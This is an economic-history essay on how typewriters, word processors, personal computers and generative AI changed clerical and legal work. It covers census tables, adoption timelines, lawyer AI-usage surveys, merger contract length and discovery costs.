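The gaps in the early census matter more for the scriveners. Rashid argues that the typewriter "replaced very few workers", and the number of men in the new occupation did rise, from 27,000 in 1900 to 87,000 in 1940. But a man who copied deeds in 1880 was probably recorded as a clerk or copyist, outside the small group of stenographers and secretaries that she starts from. These tables therefore don't show how many copyists lost their work or what they did next. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930* warns that some of the figures from before 1910 are "at best, only roughly comparable" with later ones.

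### Whether the typewriter created the jobs

The number of typists grew as typewriters spread, but Davies thinks the demand for more office work came first. Inventors had been trying to build writing machines since 1714, but for more than a century no company would manufacture one. William Burt, an American, built a working model in 1829 and could not find a backer in Detroit or New York. In her view, small offices with little paperwork had no use for such a machine, and the typewriter sold only once companies that grew very large after the Civil War needed far more letters and records.

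Hoke agrees that businesses were growing and overwhelmed by paperwork, but he gives the typewriter a bigger role. He does not think business demand can explain why it appeared, because nobody in business was trying to invent one. He calls the typewriter the catalyst that joined forces already at work. He writes that women would probably have entered offices eventually without it, but that it was largely why they entered when they did. He also admits that both his account and the earlier ones had almost no solid data behind them.

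Burt's story is weaker evidence than Davies suggests, because his machine was slower than a pen. Investors may have turned it down for that reason alone. The census counts are more useful. They cover bookkeepers, cashiers, accountants, clerks, stenographers and typists, but not shop clerks.

| Year | All clerical workers | Stenographers and typists | Their share of clerical workers |
|---|---|---|---|
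| 1870 | 74,000 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 1880 | 150,000 | 5,000 | 3% |
| 1890 | 381,000 | 33,000 | 9% |
| 1900 | 708,000 | 112,000 | 16% |
| 1910 | 1,524,000 | 317,000 | 21% |
| 1920 | 2,838,000 | 615,000 | 22% |
| 1930 | 3,739,000 | 811,000 | 22% |

Clerical employment doubled in the 1870s, when hardly any office had a typewriter. It grew two and a half times in the 1880s, then roughly doubled in each of the next three decades. If the typewriter had caused the growth of offices, that growth should have sped up a lot once the machine was common, but it sped up only in the 1880s. This supports Davies. Women also entered clerical jobs that did not depend on the typewriter. In 1900 about 60 percent of women clerical workers were neither stenographers nor typists.

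The last column partly supports Hoke. Stenographers and typists went from almost nothing to a fifth of clerical workers by 1910, so the machine clearly changed which jobs offices had. After 1910 they grew only as fast as the rest of the office. If they had kept their 1900 share until 1930, the growth of offices alone would have produced about two-thirds of the increase in their numbers. This calculation doesn't explain why offices grew. Cheaper typing may have been one reason, and the table cannot separate its effect from that of the growth of big business.

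The dispute matters because the expansion view assumes that cheaper documents caused the extra work. If Davies is right, typing jobs grew mostly because companies wanted more documents at any given price, and the typewriter happened to be the cheapest way to make them. AI could then have the same effect on jobs only if something else caused a similar boom in demand.

Rotella (1981), in *The Transformation of the American Office*, found that the dates when offices adopted new machines and methods between 1870 and 1930 closely matched the dates when they began to hire women. She argues that the new methods reduced the need for skills that were useful in only one firm. An old-style clerk had to learn his employer's particular books and customers, whereas a typist could learn her trade at a school and use it anywhere. This fits Hoke's report of about 1,300 private schools of shorthand and typing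 in 1890. The change would also have suited employers who expected women to leave when they married, because they lost little training when a typist left. The matching dates do not rule out a third cause behind both changes, most obviously the growth of large companies.

Rashid tries to isolate the effect of typing jobs by comparing counties. A simple comparison would mislead, since counties with many typists may also have had more liberal attitudes to women's work. She therefore predicts how many typists each county should have gained, using only the industries it had in 1880 and how many typists each industry hired nationally by 1920. The predicted gain is

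predicted gain in county c = Σ (share of the county's workers in industry k in 1880) × (national rise in typists in industry k, as a percentage of the industry's 1880 workforce)

with the sum running over all industries. Suppose that insurance nationally added typists equal to 30 percent of its 1880 workforce, while building added only 2 percent. A county with 10 percent of its workers in insurance and 90 percent in building would have a predicted gain of 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 2 = 4.8 points. A neighbouring county with 1 percent in insurance and 99 percent in building would have a predicted gain of about 2.3 points. Economists call this a shift-share design.

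Rashid found that each extra point of predicted gain raised the share of women in the labour force in 1920 by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on which other differences between people and places she accounted for. It also lowered the share of women who were married by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and the share with children by 1.0 to 2.2 points. White women mostly moved into offices. Black women, whom offices rarely hired as typists, moved into domestic service, partly to do the housework that White women had left. She estimates that without the typewriter, 1.7 million fewer women would have been in the labour force in 1920.

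In her checks, the predicted gains were unrelated to how many women worked in a county before the typewriter arrived. The results also held when she replaced the American hiring figures with Canadian ones, and when she compared the other counties with the 49 that already had a Women's Christian Association, the organisation that ran the first typing courses for women.

Rashid's estimate still looks high as a measure of the typewriter's effect. There were only about 584,000 women typists and secretaries in 1920, so two-thirds of the 1.7 million would have to be women in other jobs. Domestic service accounts for some of them, but explaining the rest would take a very large knock-on effect. She also assumes that industries hired more typists because of the invention. Davies would answer that insurers and railways were building large offices anyway and would have hired many of these women without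 typewriters. Canadian companies were probably growing for the same reasons, so the Canadian check does not settle this. Rashid's results are good evidence that women went out to work where office jobs appeared, but weaker evidence that the typewriter created those jobs.

### From the secretary's desk to the lawyer's keyboard

By the middle of the twentieth century, secretaries did most of the typing in law offices, and they also answered the telephone, kept the files and arranged meetings. Deming's Forked Lightning reports that large companies had begun to put some of their secretaries into pools, which sent typists to managers as needed. The central word processing departments of the 1970s took this further, because an expensive machine paid for itself only if somebody used it all day, and a private secretary who typed for a fifth of her time could not do that. Offices that adopted central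 typing therefore divided the secretary's job much as earlier offices had divided the copyist's, leaving the secretary with the work other than typing.

Once personal computers were cheap enough to put on every desk, there was no reason to share machines, and a lawyer who could type could skip both the typing department and the secretary. An attorney at the firm Foley & Lardner described the change after 25 years there. When he started, the firm used an early version of the word processor WordPerfect, and his assistant, who had been there for more than thirty years, needed help to understand that the mouse did not go on the floor like a sewing machine pedal. Over the years, associates (junior lawyers) used assistants less and less because they typed about as well and knew the programs better, and dictation disappeared.

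Firms let lawyers do their own typing, even though a lawyer's hour costs a client far more than a secretary's, probably because typing stopped being a separate job. When a lawyer writes by hand and gives the pages to a typist, the words have to be written out twice. When a lawyer composes at the keyboard, the typing fits into the pauses for thought, and the page is finished as soon as the wording is right.

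This was an unusual case of task reallocation (moving a task from one kind of worker to another) because the work went from lower-paid workers to higher-paid ones. The Kansas lawyers who filled in their own printed forms had done something similar on a small scale. In both cases the tool made the work so quick that explaining it to someone else took longer than doing it.

When that attorney began his career, each secretary served one partner and two associates. By the time he wrote, most served five, six or seven lawyers. At those ratios, a firm with 300 lawyers would have gone from 100 secretaries to between 43 and 60, and it would have had to grow to at least 500 lawyers to keep all 100 busy. This is one lawyer's memory of one firm, and other firms may have changed faster or slower.

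National figures show the same pattern, but they combine legal secretaries with all other secretaries. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, used census returns from 1880 to 2000 and the government's large annual household survey for later years, and sorted the jobs into consistent categories. They measured each job's share of employment rather than the number of jobs because the workforce changed so much. They found that jobs like secretary and administrative assistant, together with routine back-office jobs such as billing, fell by more than half as a share of all jobs after 1990. Managers and business analysts grew rapidly over the same years.

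According to Deming's essay in Forked Lightning, secretaries now make up about the same share of jobs as in 1920. By census figures, that share is about 2 percent, down from nearly 5 percent in 1970. The number of secretaries fell much less, because about twice as many Americans now have jobs. Two percent of today's workforce is around three million people, compared with 3.9 million secretaries in 1970.

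All office and administrative support jobs together fell from 12.7 percent of workers in 1980 to 6.8 percent in 2022, and the decline sped up over time. According to Deming and colleagues, the share dropped by 12 percent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 percent in the next decade. If their categories match those in the essay, the share was about 9.9 percent in 2002 and 8.7 percent in 2012. It would then have fallen by about the same proportion in the last decade as in the two decades after 1980, when the personal computer arrived.

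These jobs had grown earlier, even though offices got new machines throughout the twentieth century. To explain this, Deming and colleagues cite research by the economist David Autor and others, who matched patents to the new job titles that the census recorded from 1940 onward. Between 1940 and 1980, the inventions that affected office clerks mostly made them more productive and added to what they did, while those that affected factory workers mostly replaced them. Electric typewriters and photocopiers fit the first group, but the personal computer fits it less well because authors could use it without a typist.

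### What watching one occupation would have missed

A forecaster in 1890 who looked only at scriveners would have been right that the occupation was finished, but he would have missed the million people who worked as stenographers, typists and secretaries forty years later. Telling scriveners not to worry because new office jobs were coming would have misled most of them, since employers gave those jobs mainly to young, unmarried women at about half of a man's pay. The new jobs helped the daughters of clerks and farmers much more than middle-aged men whose skill was clear handwriting.

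A forecaster in 1970 who looked only at secretaries would have wrongly expected their share of American workers to keep growing. It had risen by 1.5 percentage points in ten years, and three more decades at that rate would have taken it above 9 percent by 2000. The photocopier had not hurt their employment, and the first word processors were sold as a way to make typists faster. The warning signs were in other occupations, among the junior lawyers and managers who were learning to type. To foresee the decline, a forecaster would have had to ask how many of the people who gave secretaries their work could soon do it themselves.

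The total number of office jobs would also have been misleading. While it was rising, it didn't show that typists were replacing copyists, and after 1980 it fell even though lawyers and managers were typing more than ever. Today people do much of the country's typing in jobs whose titles don't mention it, so the number of typists is a poor measure of how much people type.

The same thing may already be happening to junior lawyers. The attorney at Foley & Lardner reports that software now sorts the documents that new graduates once read through, and that associates now do analysis and strategy that used to be done mostly by more senior lawyers. He expects these associates to bring in more work than their predecessors did, but thinks legal assistants may disappear within a few years. If he is right, the number of associates could hold steady for years while software takes over most of their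 old tasks.

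## How quickly offices adopted each machine

Secretaries' share of American jobs fell steeply after 1990, a quarter-century after IBM sold its first word processor. Anyone forecasting from this history therefore needs to know how long each machine took to spread and what counts as widespread use.

Adoption can mean the share of offices that own a machine, the share of people who use it, or the share of work they do on it. The share of work matters most for jobs, but the records almost never include it. For law, the closest thing to a common measure is the number of years from a machine's first sale until most law offices, or most lawyers, used it. Even that takes some guesswork before the mid-1980s, because there were few surveys.

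### Printed books in English law

William Caxton set up England's first printing press at Westminster in 1476, and English law books were soon in print. *He Creditted More the Printed Booke* (Williams, 2010) lists a digest of cases that a printer in Rouen made for the London printer Richard Pynson in 1490, a more successful digest from 1516 and a law dictionary from 1523.

Lawyers took much longer to rely on such books. In *What lawyers' response to the printing press tells us*, an article for the news site Legal Cheek, Holmes thinks print became prevalent in English legal culture nearly 150 years after Caxton, which would be the 1620s. Williams finds that when judges of the time appealed to "the books", they seem to have meant only printed ones, which fits that date. In a 1630 case about a gate across a highway, a judge named Croke argued that no law book called an open gate a nuisance,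 so a point's absence from the printed books could by then count against it.

Holmes gives several reasons for the delay. Law students learned mainly by listening and debating at the Inns of Court, the London societies that trained barristers. Many legal texts were in a kind of French that few people outside the law read, so printers had a small market. Lawyers also profited from the scarcity of legal knowledge, and the Inns controlled who saw the manuscripts until clerks began quietly selling them to printers. *The commoning of the common law* (Ross, 1998) traces a debate from 1520 to 1640 over whether publishing the law would invite laymen to misuse it.

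Printing is a poor guide to how quickly offices adopted later machines. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) cites an estimate that a press printed 3,600 pages a day when a skilled copyist could write 40. Printing still took more than a century to change how people worked, partly because printers had to build presses, a paper supply and a book trade from nothing. Hua argues that AI faces no such barrier because it runs on equipment that offices already have.

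### The typewriter in business and in law

James Densmore, the typewriter's first promoter, had a batch made in Milwaukee in 1872. Telegraphers and shorthand reporters bought most of them, and businessmen bought almost none. Remington's version went on sale in July 1874 at $125, and *Woman's Place is at the Typewriter* reports that only 400 had sold by the end of the year, a rate of about 800 a year. Hoke puts Remington's sales for 1881 at 1,200, only half as many again after seven years.

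Typewriter sales then rose from 1,400 in 1882 to 14,000 in 1887, doubling about every year and a half. In 1888 Remington was making more than 1,500 machines a month, or about 18,000 a year, so growth had already slowed. Davies thinks factories could not keep up with demand, and notes that Remington neglected foreign orders to serve American buyers. Hoke thinks the industry met demand with little trouble. If Davies is right, offices wanted typewriters somewhat earlier than the sales figures suggest.

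Hoke writes that a business firm without a typewriter was unusual by 1890. This is believable for firms that employed clerks. If its sales grew evenly between 1882 and 1887, Remington sold about 35,000 machines in those six years, and three more years at the 1888 rate would have added 54,000. The 1890 census counted 381,000 clerical workers, so Remington alone would have sold roughly one machine for every four of them, though some machines went abroad or wore out.

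Hua gives a much slower timetable, with resistance until 1885, growth until 1920 and saturation by 1930. He and Hoke are probably measuring different things, since a firm with one typewriter had adopted it in Hoke's sense even if its clerks still wrote most letters by hand. The census provides a check on both timetables. The share of clerical workers who were stenographers or typists stopped growing in about 1910, so offices had probably finished reorganising around the typewriter by then.

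Law offices adopted the typewriter later than other businesses. Hoeflich told the University of Kansas that typists replaced scriveners "very quickly", but he also dates the transformation of the law office to the beginning of the twentieth century, more than 25 years after the typewriter went on sale. He may mean that the replacement was quick once it began. In a *Financial History* article on New York's old firms, Oller (2020) also dates the switch from male copyists to women typists to around 1900, and adds that men at the Seward firm on Wall Street drew up documents in longhand until the mid-1880s.

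Government law offices were no faster. The office that published New York State's court decisions probably had no typewriters before 1895, according to the New York Courts' *Editorial Technology*.

Lawyers had less reason than railways or insurers to adopt machines quickly. Oller describes the typical nineteenth-century law office as one lawyer, or two partners, with a few young clerks who worked unpaid for several years in exchange for a desk and the use of the library. Copying papers was part of their training, so a lawyer saved no wages by buying a machine to do it. That changed as firms grew and began to pay their junior lawyers. Paul Cravath, a new partner at the Seward firm, made paying them a principle after 1899.

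### Word processors, first for secretaries and then for lawyers

Lawyers seem to have paid little attention to IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter of 1964 until the 1970s. The *Practical Lawyer* was still introducing its readers to word processing in October 1971, when it published *Electronic Word Processing for the Law Office* (Harvey, 1971), which describes a system built around remote-controlled dictating machines. A year later, the judges of one federal appeals court, who worked in widely scattered cities, had IBM typewriters that stored text on magnetic cards. The Federal Judicial Center's *Pilot Project Communicating Automatic Typewriters Report 1973* (1973) explains that the court's chief judge worried about delays in passing draft opinions between them. The *ABA Journal*, the magazine of the American Bar Association, dates the computer revolution in law firms to the same years, when Wang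 began selling them word processing computers.

Most firms adopted word processing later. The Washington State Bar News (September 1980) ran one article on choosing a system for a large firm, another on a small firm's decision to buy one, and a third giving general advice. Shuey (1982), in *Legal Technology*, told Colorado lawyers that automation's penetration of the legal market was still "quite limited". By 1986, according to FindLaw's *Life, Law and the Pursuit of Balance*, a lawyer who called his firm computerised usually meant that the secretaries used a computer for typing and billing. These accounts suggest that most law firm secretaries had word processors by the mid-1980s, about twenty years after the first machine, but they are too scattered to give a percentage.

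The figures are much better for computers that lawyers used themselves. Chicago-Kent College of Law began surveying the 500 largest American firms in 1986, and Shiels's *Technology Update* reports how many of their lawyers had a workstation on their desks, at first usually a terminal connected to a central computer. LawSites' *Chronology of Legal Technology* (2010) records ABA survey results for small firms. The ABA Journal (1993) has a figure for medium-sized firms, and LawSites' *ABA Releases Results of Annual Tech* (2003) gives one for lawyers in private practice as a whole.

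| Year | Lawyers counted | What they had or used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 500 largest firms | Workstation on the desk | 7% |
| 1990 | Small firms | Personal computer | 59% |
| 1993 | Medium-sized firms | Computer, used personally | Over 67% |
| 1995 | 500 largest firms | Workstation on the desk | 88% |
| 1995 | Solo and small firms | Personal computer | 87% |
| 2002 | All private practice | Computer for work | Over 98% |

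Large firms passed the halfway mark at the start of the 1990s. Only a little over a fifth of them answered the survey each year, and firms proud of their computers may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower. Small firms were level with large ones by 1995. A personal computer suited a lawyer with no typing department at least as well as one with a large staff.

The United States was probably ahead of Britain. In a 1998 survey reported in the Society for Computers and Law's *Investing in Computers*, only 33 percent of practices had put computers on all their partners' desks, hardly more than in 1995. This measure is stricter than the American one, since a single partner without a computer excludes a firm, but the small change over three years still shows that adoption in a profession can stall well before it is complete.

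### How many lawyers use AI, and how often

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within three years most American lawyers were using generative AI. 8am, which sells software to law firms, surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that nearly 70 percent used it for work. The share had more than doubled in a year, so it must have been below 35 percent in 2024. Desktop computers took two or three years to make roughly the same climb in the largest firms.

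Three surveys from 2026 asked about AI use at work or how often lawyers used AI. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on responses from more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) covers law firms and in-house lawyers. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) reports on a LexisNexis survey of more than 500 legal professionals in the United Kingdom.

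| What the survey counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI at work | 83% | Bloomberg Law |
| Uses generative AI for work | Nearly 70% | LawSites |
| Uses AI at least once a week (law firms) | 70% | Law360 |
| Uses AI several times a week or daily | 66% | LawFuel |
| Uses AI three or more times a week (law firms) | 47% | Law360 |
| Uses AI every day | 34% | LawFuel |
| Completely dependent on AI (large firms) | 15% | LawFuel |

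The first two rows come closest to measuring whether lawyers have tried AI, because a lawyer who asks for one summary a month can truthfully answer yes. Regular use is lower but rising fast. Law360 found that 27 percent used it three or more times a week in 2025. These surveys probably overstate use a little, because companies that sell AI tools ran some of them and lawyers who like AI may be more likely to answer.

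These surveys show how many lawyers use AI, but they don't measure how much of the work it does. A lawyer who works forty hours a week and has an AI model summarise new cases for half an hour every Monday is a weekly user, but AI touches only about 1 percent of her time. Another lawyer who drafts every contract with AI may give the same answer. The lawyers Bloomberg Law surveyed described something short of an "efficiency bombshell", which suggests that in mid-2026 many lawyers still used AI for only a small part of their work.

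Firms have moved less evenly than individuals. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details said they used AI tools made for legal work in 2025. Among mid-sized firms, 63 percent had formally adopted generative AI, most often Microsoft Copilot, according to LawSites' *Legal Industry Reaches AI Tipping Point*. But most firms in the 8am survey had no AI policy or training. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), which compares surveys by Clio, Thomson Reuters and 8am, finds that the tools spread faster than the rules, training and connections to other software that would make their use consistent.

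### Two months against several decades

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release. People often contrast this with the typewriter's adoption, which by Hua's dates took 56 years, from 1874 to 1930. That would make AI more than 300 times as fast.

The comparison mixes two kinds of adoption, because two months is how long it took for a great many people around the world to try a free website, and 56 years is how long it took for nearly all American offices to do their writing on a machine they had to buy. Mark Twain was the typewriter's equivalent of an early ChatGPT user. He bought one in 1874 after a saleswoman typed 57 words a minute in front of him, then found back at his hotel that she had typed the same memorised words on every slip. He reached twelve words a minute himself, went back to the pen for business, and kept the machine to astonish visitors.

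Counting from first sale to use by most lawyers or law offices gives a fairer picture:

| Technology | First sold | Most lawyers or law offices using it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed law books (England) | 1476 | 1620s | About 150 |
| Typewriter | 1874 | About 1900 | About 25 |
| Word processor, used by secretaries | 1964 | Mid-1980s | About 20 |
| Personal computer, used by lawyers | 1977 | About 1990 | About 13 |
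| Generative AI | 2022 | 2025 | 3 |

On this measure AI spread through the legal profession about eight times as fast as the typewriter and four times as fast as the personal computer. By Hoke's date of 1890 for business offices generally, the typewriter took 16 years, about five times as long as AI's three. AI is still easily the fastest, partly because nearly every American lawyer already had a computer and an internet connection when ChatGPT appeared, whereas Remington had to persuade each office to buy a machine and find somebody to operate it.

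A machine can also change who does the work long after it arrives. At the Seward firm, the male copyists stayed for about fifteen years after longhand drafting ended. During those years the office was so informal that an office boy kept the index to its papers in his head. Cravath introduced a filing system and a librarian in 1899. Law firms likewise had word processors for a decade or more before their lawyers did much of their own typing.

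Lawyers passed the first of these dates with AI in 2025 but do not seem to have reached the second. Nearly a third of the mid-sized firms' leaders expected AI to change how they bill, but the structural changes they anticipated had not yet appeared. Hua expects any one organisation to need 15 to 30 years to rebuild its routines around AI. That range is only an extrapolation from earlier machines, which improved more slowly than AI models do, and it would be shorter if new firms overtook slow ones, as Amodei suggests they may.

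### Why offices waited

Price slowed adoption of the word processor more than that of the typewriter. A typewriter cost $125, about as much as a hundred copies of a 3,000-word deed at Melville's four cents per hundred words, so a busy office could recover the cost within months. IBM's tape machine cost $7,875 in 1972, so firms shared them. Personal computers got much cheaper just before lawyers took them up. According to LawSites, IBM's XT model cost $5,675 with a hard disk in 1983, and an upgraded version with twice the disk space cost $2,895 three years later. Price hardly stops lawyers from starting with AI, since they can use free versions on the computers they already have.

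Defects mattered in the adoption of every machine. The typewriters of the 1870s were awkward and slow, and Davies thinks many firms saw them as more of an expense than an asset. AI can invent facts and court cases. In LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), 39 percent of legal professionals named inaccurate or fabricated output as their biggest concern, and 81 percent of firm leaders in the survey of mid-sized firms reported worries about reliability and risk. These worries have done little to stop lawyers from using AI, probably because a bad answer wastes a few minutes, while a firm that bought a bad typewriter was out $125. They do limit how much work lawyers hand over. Somebody has to check an AI draft against the sources, much as scriveners once read copies aloud against the original. Carbon paper spared offices from checking copies, but nothing comparable does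 so for AI drafts.

Etiquette held back the typewriter and, in law, almost anything new. A Texas insurance agent took offence at a typed letter because he thought the sender had gone to a printer for fear he couldn't read handwriting. For a while, firms had stenographers write out dictated letters in a fine longhand. The lawyer Clarence Seward refused to use the lift his firm installed in 1885, and stayed at home when he did not feel like climbing the stairs. As late as 1911, some older partners at another New York firm believed that lawyers could communicate with dignity only by handwritten messages delivered by hand. With AI, social pressure mostly encourages adoption. Lawyers surveyed by Bloomberg Law named competition as the main reason firms adopt it.

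Training was a serious obstacle when a machine needed a skilled operator. In 1881, New York's Young Women's Christian Association bought six Remingtons to teach eight women to type in a six-month course. Even people who could already type resisted change. Therese Landry, a secretary in the office that published New York's court decisions, returned from her honeymoon to find that an electric typewriter had replaced her manual one. Her managers refused to give the old one back, and she later said they were right because she would never have learned the new one otherwise. Lawyers can ask an AI model for help in ordinary English, so they need little training to begin. The D.C. Bar reports that the share who called a lack of AI knowledge a significant barrier fell from 38 percent to 20 percent in a year, even though 54 percent of firms offered no structured training. Learning when to distrust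 the answer is harder, and Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA's Second Report* (2025) warns that most legal professionals now use AI without fully understanding its practical and ethical problems.

AI faces more resistance from rules than the typewriter did. Lawyers have a duty to keep clients' secrets, and data security was the top concern in the 8am survey. Lawyers had a similar worry when telephones reached New York in 1878. Many doubted that their calls were private, perhaps because a single exchange, called "Law", handled all of them. They got used to the telephone, though in 1911 the older partners were still not quite used to it. The ABA's guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512, explains how the duty of confidentiality applies to these tools, and lawyers remain responsible for checking the results.

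These duties slow lawyers' adoption of AI but don't prevent it. The licensing rules that Curl and colleagues describe restrict companies that serve the public directly more than they restrict law firms, so AI may spread much faster inside law firms than among people who cannot afford a lawyer.

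## Whether cheaper documents meant more and longer documents

The expansion view assumes that people produce more documents when documents get cheaper to make. Adoption figures cannot test this, because an office can adopt word processors without writing more or longer documents. A good test would count documents, or the words in them, before and after some offices adopted a machine, and compare those offices with ones that didn't. Hardly anyone has collected such counts. The best figures on length cover company mergers and appeal courts, and the best figures on the number of documents cover federal lawsuits since ChatGPT's release.

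### Merger agreements

Coates (2016), in *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?*, measured 564 American merger agreements, the contracts by which one company buys another, from 1994 to 2014. Curl and colleagues, who cite him, give the years as 1996 to 2016. To keep the deals comparable, he included only cash offers of more than $100 million by American buyers for publicly traded American companies, and he left out heavily regulated industries such as banking. The average contract grew from 16,994 words to 44,730, or from 35 single-spaced pages to 88. It gained about 1,200 words a year, and the growth remained after he accounted for the size and type of deal.

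Coates considered three explanations. Lawyers might pad contracts because clients can't judge the quality of the drafting but can see the effort. They might add terms in reaction to new laws, lawsuits and financial shocks. They might also invent better ways of completing a deal. Padding should add words but no substance, so he compared 50 contracts from the start of the period with 50 from the end, section by section.

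| Term in the contract | 1994–97 | 2011–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Company for sale vouches for its disclosure controls | 0% | 83% |
| Company for sale vouches that it has paid no bribes | 3% | 38% |
| Both sides cooperate over shareholder lawsuits | 21% | 75% |
| Both sides give up the right to a jury | 5% | Over 98% |
| A named court hears any dispute | 21% | Over 98% |
| Buyer may withdraw if it can't raise the money | 67% | 0% |

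Most of these changes follow events outside the contract. The terms on disclosure controls copy the language of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Terms on bribery spread as prosecutors brought more cases, and terms on courts and juries spread as more buyers and sellers sued each other over failed deals.

Coates also found an invention, the top-up option, which first appeared in his sample in 1999. It lets a buyer who has bought most of the shares from shareholders buy enough extra ones from the company to reach 90 percent, at which point it can finish the merger without a shareholder meeting. Deals with the option took 56 days on average, against 71 for similar offers without it and 104 for ordinary mergers. He does not claim that the option caused all of the difference.

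The terms that were new or much more common are good evidence against the idea that lawyers only padded, but they explain only part of the growth. They came to 8,591 words, which is about a fifth of a late contract and roughly 31 percent of the 27,700 or so words that contracts gained over the whole period. Coates calls his estimate a lower bound, but he also writes that "most of the growth in contracts remains unexplained". He found some padding too, such as contracts that call the same option irrevocable twice.

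Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns are harsher. They compared 12,000 merger agreements with earlier ones and concluded that lawyers rewrote more than half of a typical agreement, mostly without changing its substance. Coates objects that their method seems to treat a moved comma like a new clause, and that they ignored the growth in length. He is a former partner at a leading merger firm, so he knows how lawyers draft these contracts but may be inclined to defend them.

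Coates did not test whether word processing caused the growth, and his sample could not have shown its effect. Most lawyers at the largest firms already had computers on their desks by 1995, so he had almost no contracts from before computers to compare. Word processing probably made the growth possible without causing it, since lawyers still needed a reason to add clauses. A typist working at 60 words a minute would need more than twelve hours to retype a contract of 44,730 words, and merger lawyers go through many drafts. Once a computer could print each new draft, lawyers could add a clause without worrying about the retyping.

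### Court opinions

Judges don't bill by the hour or have clients to impress, so their opinions should show more clearly the effect of cheaper typing alone. Complaints about long opinions are older than the word processor. Penrose (2022) quotes a lawyer who complained in 1940 that "the judges don't stop when they run out of their own words", and who partly blamed their use of typists.

The closest thing to an experiment took place in 1977 and 1978, when the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit put word processors with screens in the offices of ten judges. *The Impact of Word Processing and Electronic Mail on United States Courts* (Greenwood and Farmer, 1979) reports that typing hours fell by half and that the court prepared its signed opinions 25 percent faster and its unsigned ones 52 percent faster. None of its thirteen general findings concerns the length of opinions, so the trial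 does not show whether judges used the saved time to write more. The trial also compared cases before and after the machines arrived, with no second court as a control. Differences between judges were larger than the effect of the machines. The fastest judge took 50 days to draft a signed opinion and the slowest 100.

Records spanning decades show how document length changed but can't isolate the effect of any one machine. *An Empirical Analysis of the Length of U.S. Supreme Court Opinions* (Black and Spriggs, 2008) traces the length of the court's majority opinions over time. The legal blog Lowering the Bar, citing the New York Times, reports that the median opinion more than doubled in length after 1953 and reached a record 4,751 words in the 2009 term. The photocopier, the word processor and the personal computer all arrived during those years, so the increase alone can't show which of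 them, if any, contributed. Other causes are also possible. According to ABA Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court Sets Record for Longest Opinions Ever*, critics thought the justices' desire for unanimity sometimes made their reasoning vague and unwieldy. SCOTUSblog found that length varies by subject, and that opinions on mergers and natural resources, among other subjects, tend to be long. A change in the mix of cases could therefore lengthen the average opinion with no change in how judges write.

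The Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinions averaged about 12 pages in a volume from 1978 and just over 50 in one from 2008. The writer who counted the pages for Marquette Law School thinks it "obvious" that computers and word processing had an effect. They may have, but two volumes thirty years apart are not enough to measure how much. Wisconsin's opinions quadrupled in length over those thirty years, while the US Supreme Court's took more than fifty years to double or a little more. Judges in both courts could use the same machines, so much of the difference in growth must come from something else.

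A comparison from Canada supports the same conclusion. According to National Magazine's *A trend of systemic prolixity* (2026), the four wordiest modern justices of the Supreme Court of Canada all joined under the current chief justice, Richard Wagner. One of them, Nicholas Kasirer, averages 15,350 words when he writes alone, while the average opinion under the previous chief justice had 6,593. Word processors were common long before either group served, so they can't explain the increase. Disagreement among the justices does not fully explain it either, because unanimous rulings have also grown much longer. The study also considered newer research and writing tools, the work of law clerks, and the growing number of outside groups that take part in cases.

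### How discovery turns savings into more work

Opponents in a lawsuit can produce documents to raise each other's costs, a motive that judges don't have. Curl and colleagues explain how this works in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

One side requests documents, perhaps every email about a disputed contract. The other side must search its files, read the results, hold back anything privileged (such as advice from its lawyers) and hand over the rest. A broad request takes much less work to write than to answer. But the side that answers can retaliate by handing over far too much, so its opponent must pay lawyers to look for one damaging email among thousands.

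These tactics work because a side that faces higher costs will accept a worse settlement to avoid them. Suppose both sides expect a court to award the plaintiff $300,000, and discovery would cost each side $50,000. The plaintiff should accept any offer above $250,000, and the defendant should pay anything up to $350,000. They might settle halfway, at $300,000.

Now the plaintiff widens the request, which raises the defendant's cost to $200,000. The defendant would pay up to $500,000 to avoid this, and the halfway point moves to $375,000. The defendant responds by promising to hand over far more documents, which raises the plaintiff's cost to $200,000 as well. The plaintiff would now accept $100,000, and the halfway point returns to $300,000. If they settle for $300,000 only after their lawyers have read everything, they will have spent $400,000 on discovery instead of $100,000 and gained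 nothing.

Search software makes each document cheaper to review, but it also lets each side review more documents for the same money. Judges may unintentionally add to the volume. Federal rules require discovery requests to be proportional to the needs of the case, so if each document costs a tenth as much to review, a judge might reasonably allow ten times as many. These problems predate computers. In one paper-era lawsuit, one side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them hard to read and to nauseate the opposing lawyers.

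The figure that people most often cite for the effect of digital documents comes from a survey of Fortune 200 companies. Their average litigation costs, in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. This is an increase of 74 percent, or about 40 percent after inflation. Curl and colleagues say that the evidence on discovery is limited and that causal claims about digitisation are difficult. There are several reasons to agree with them:

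- The figures are totals for each company, so they would also rise if companies faced more lawsuits or bigger ones.
- The $250,000 threshold seems to have stayed fixed while legal fees rose, so some cases may have entered the later totals only because lawyers charged more.
- Business interests helped to sponsor the survey. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, lists the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, among its publishers.
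- Discovery accounts for between a third and a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. If that holds for these companies, their other costs must have risen by at least $13 million each, and digital documents do not obviously explain that part.

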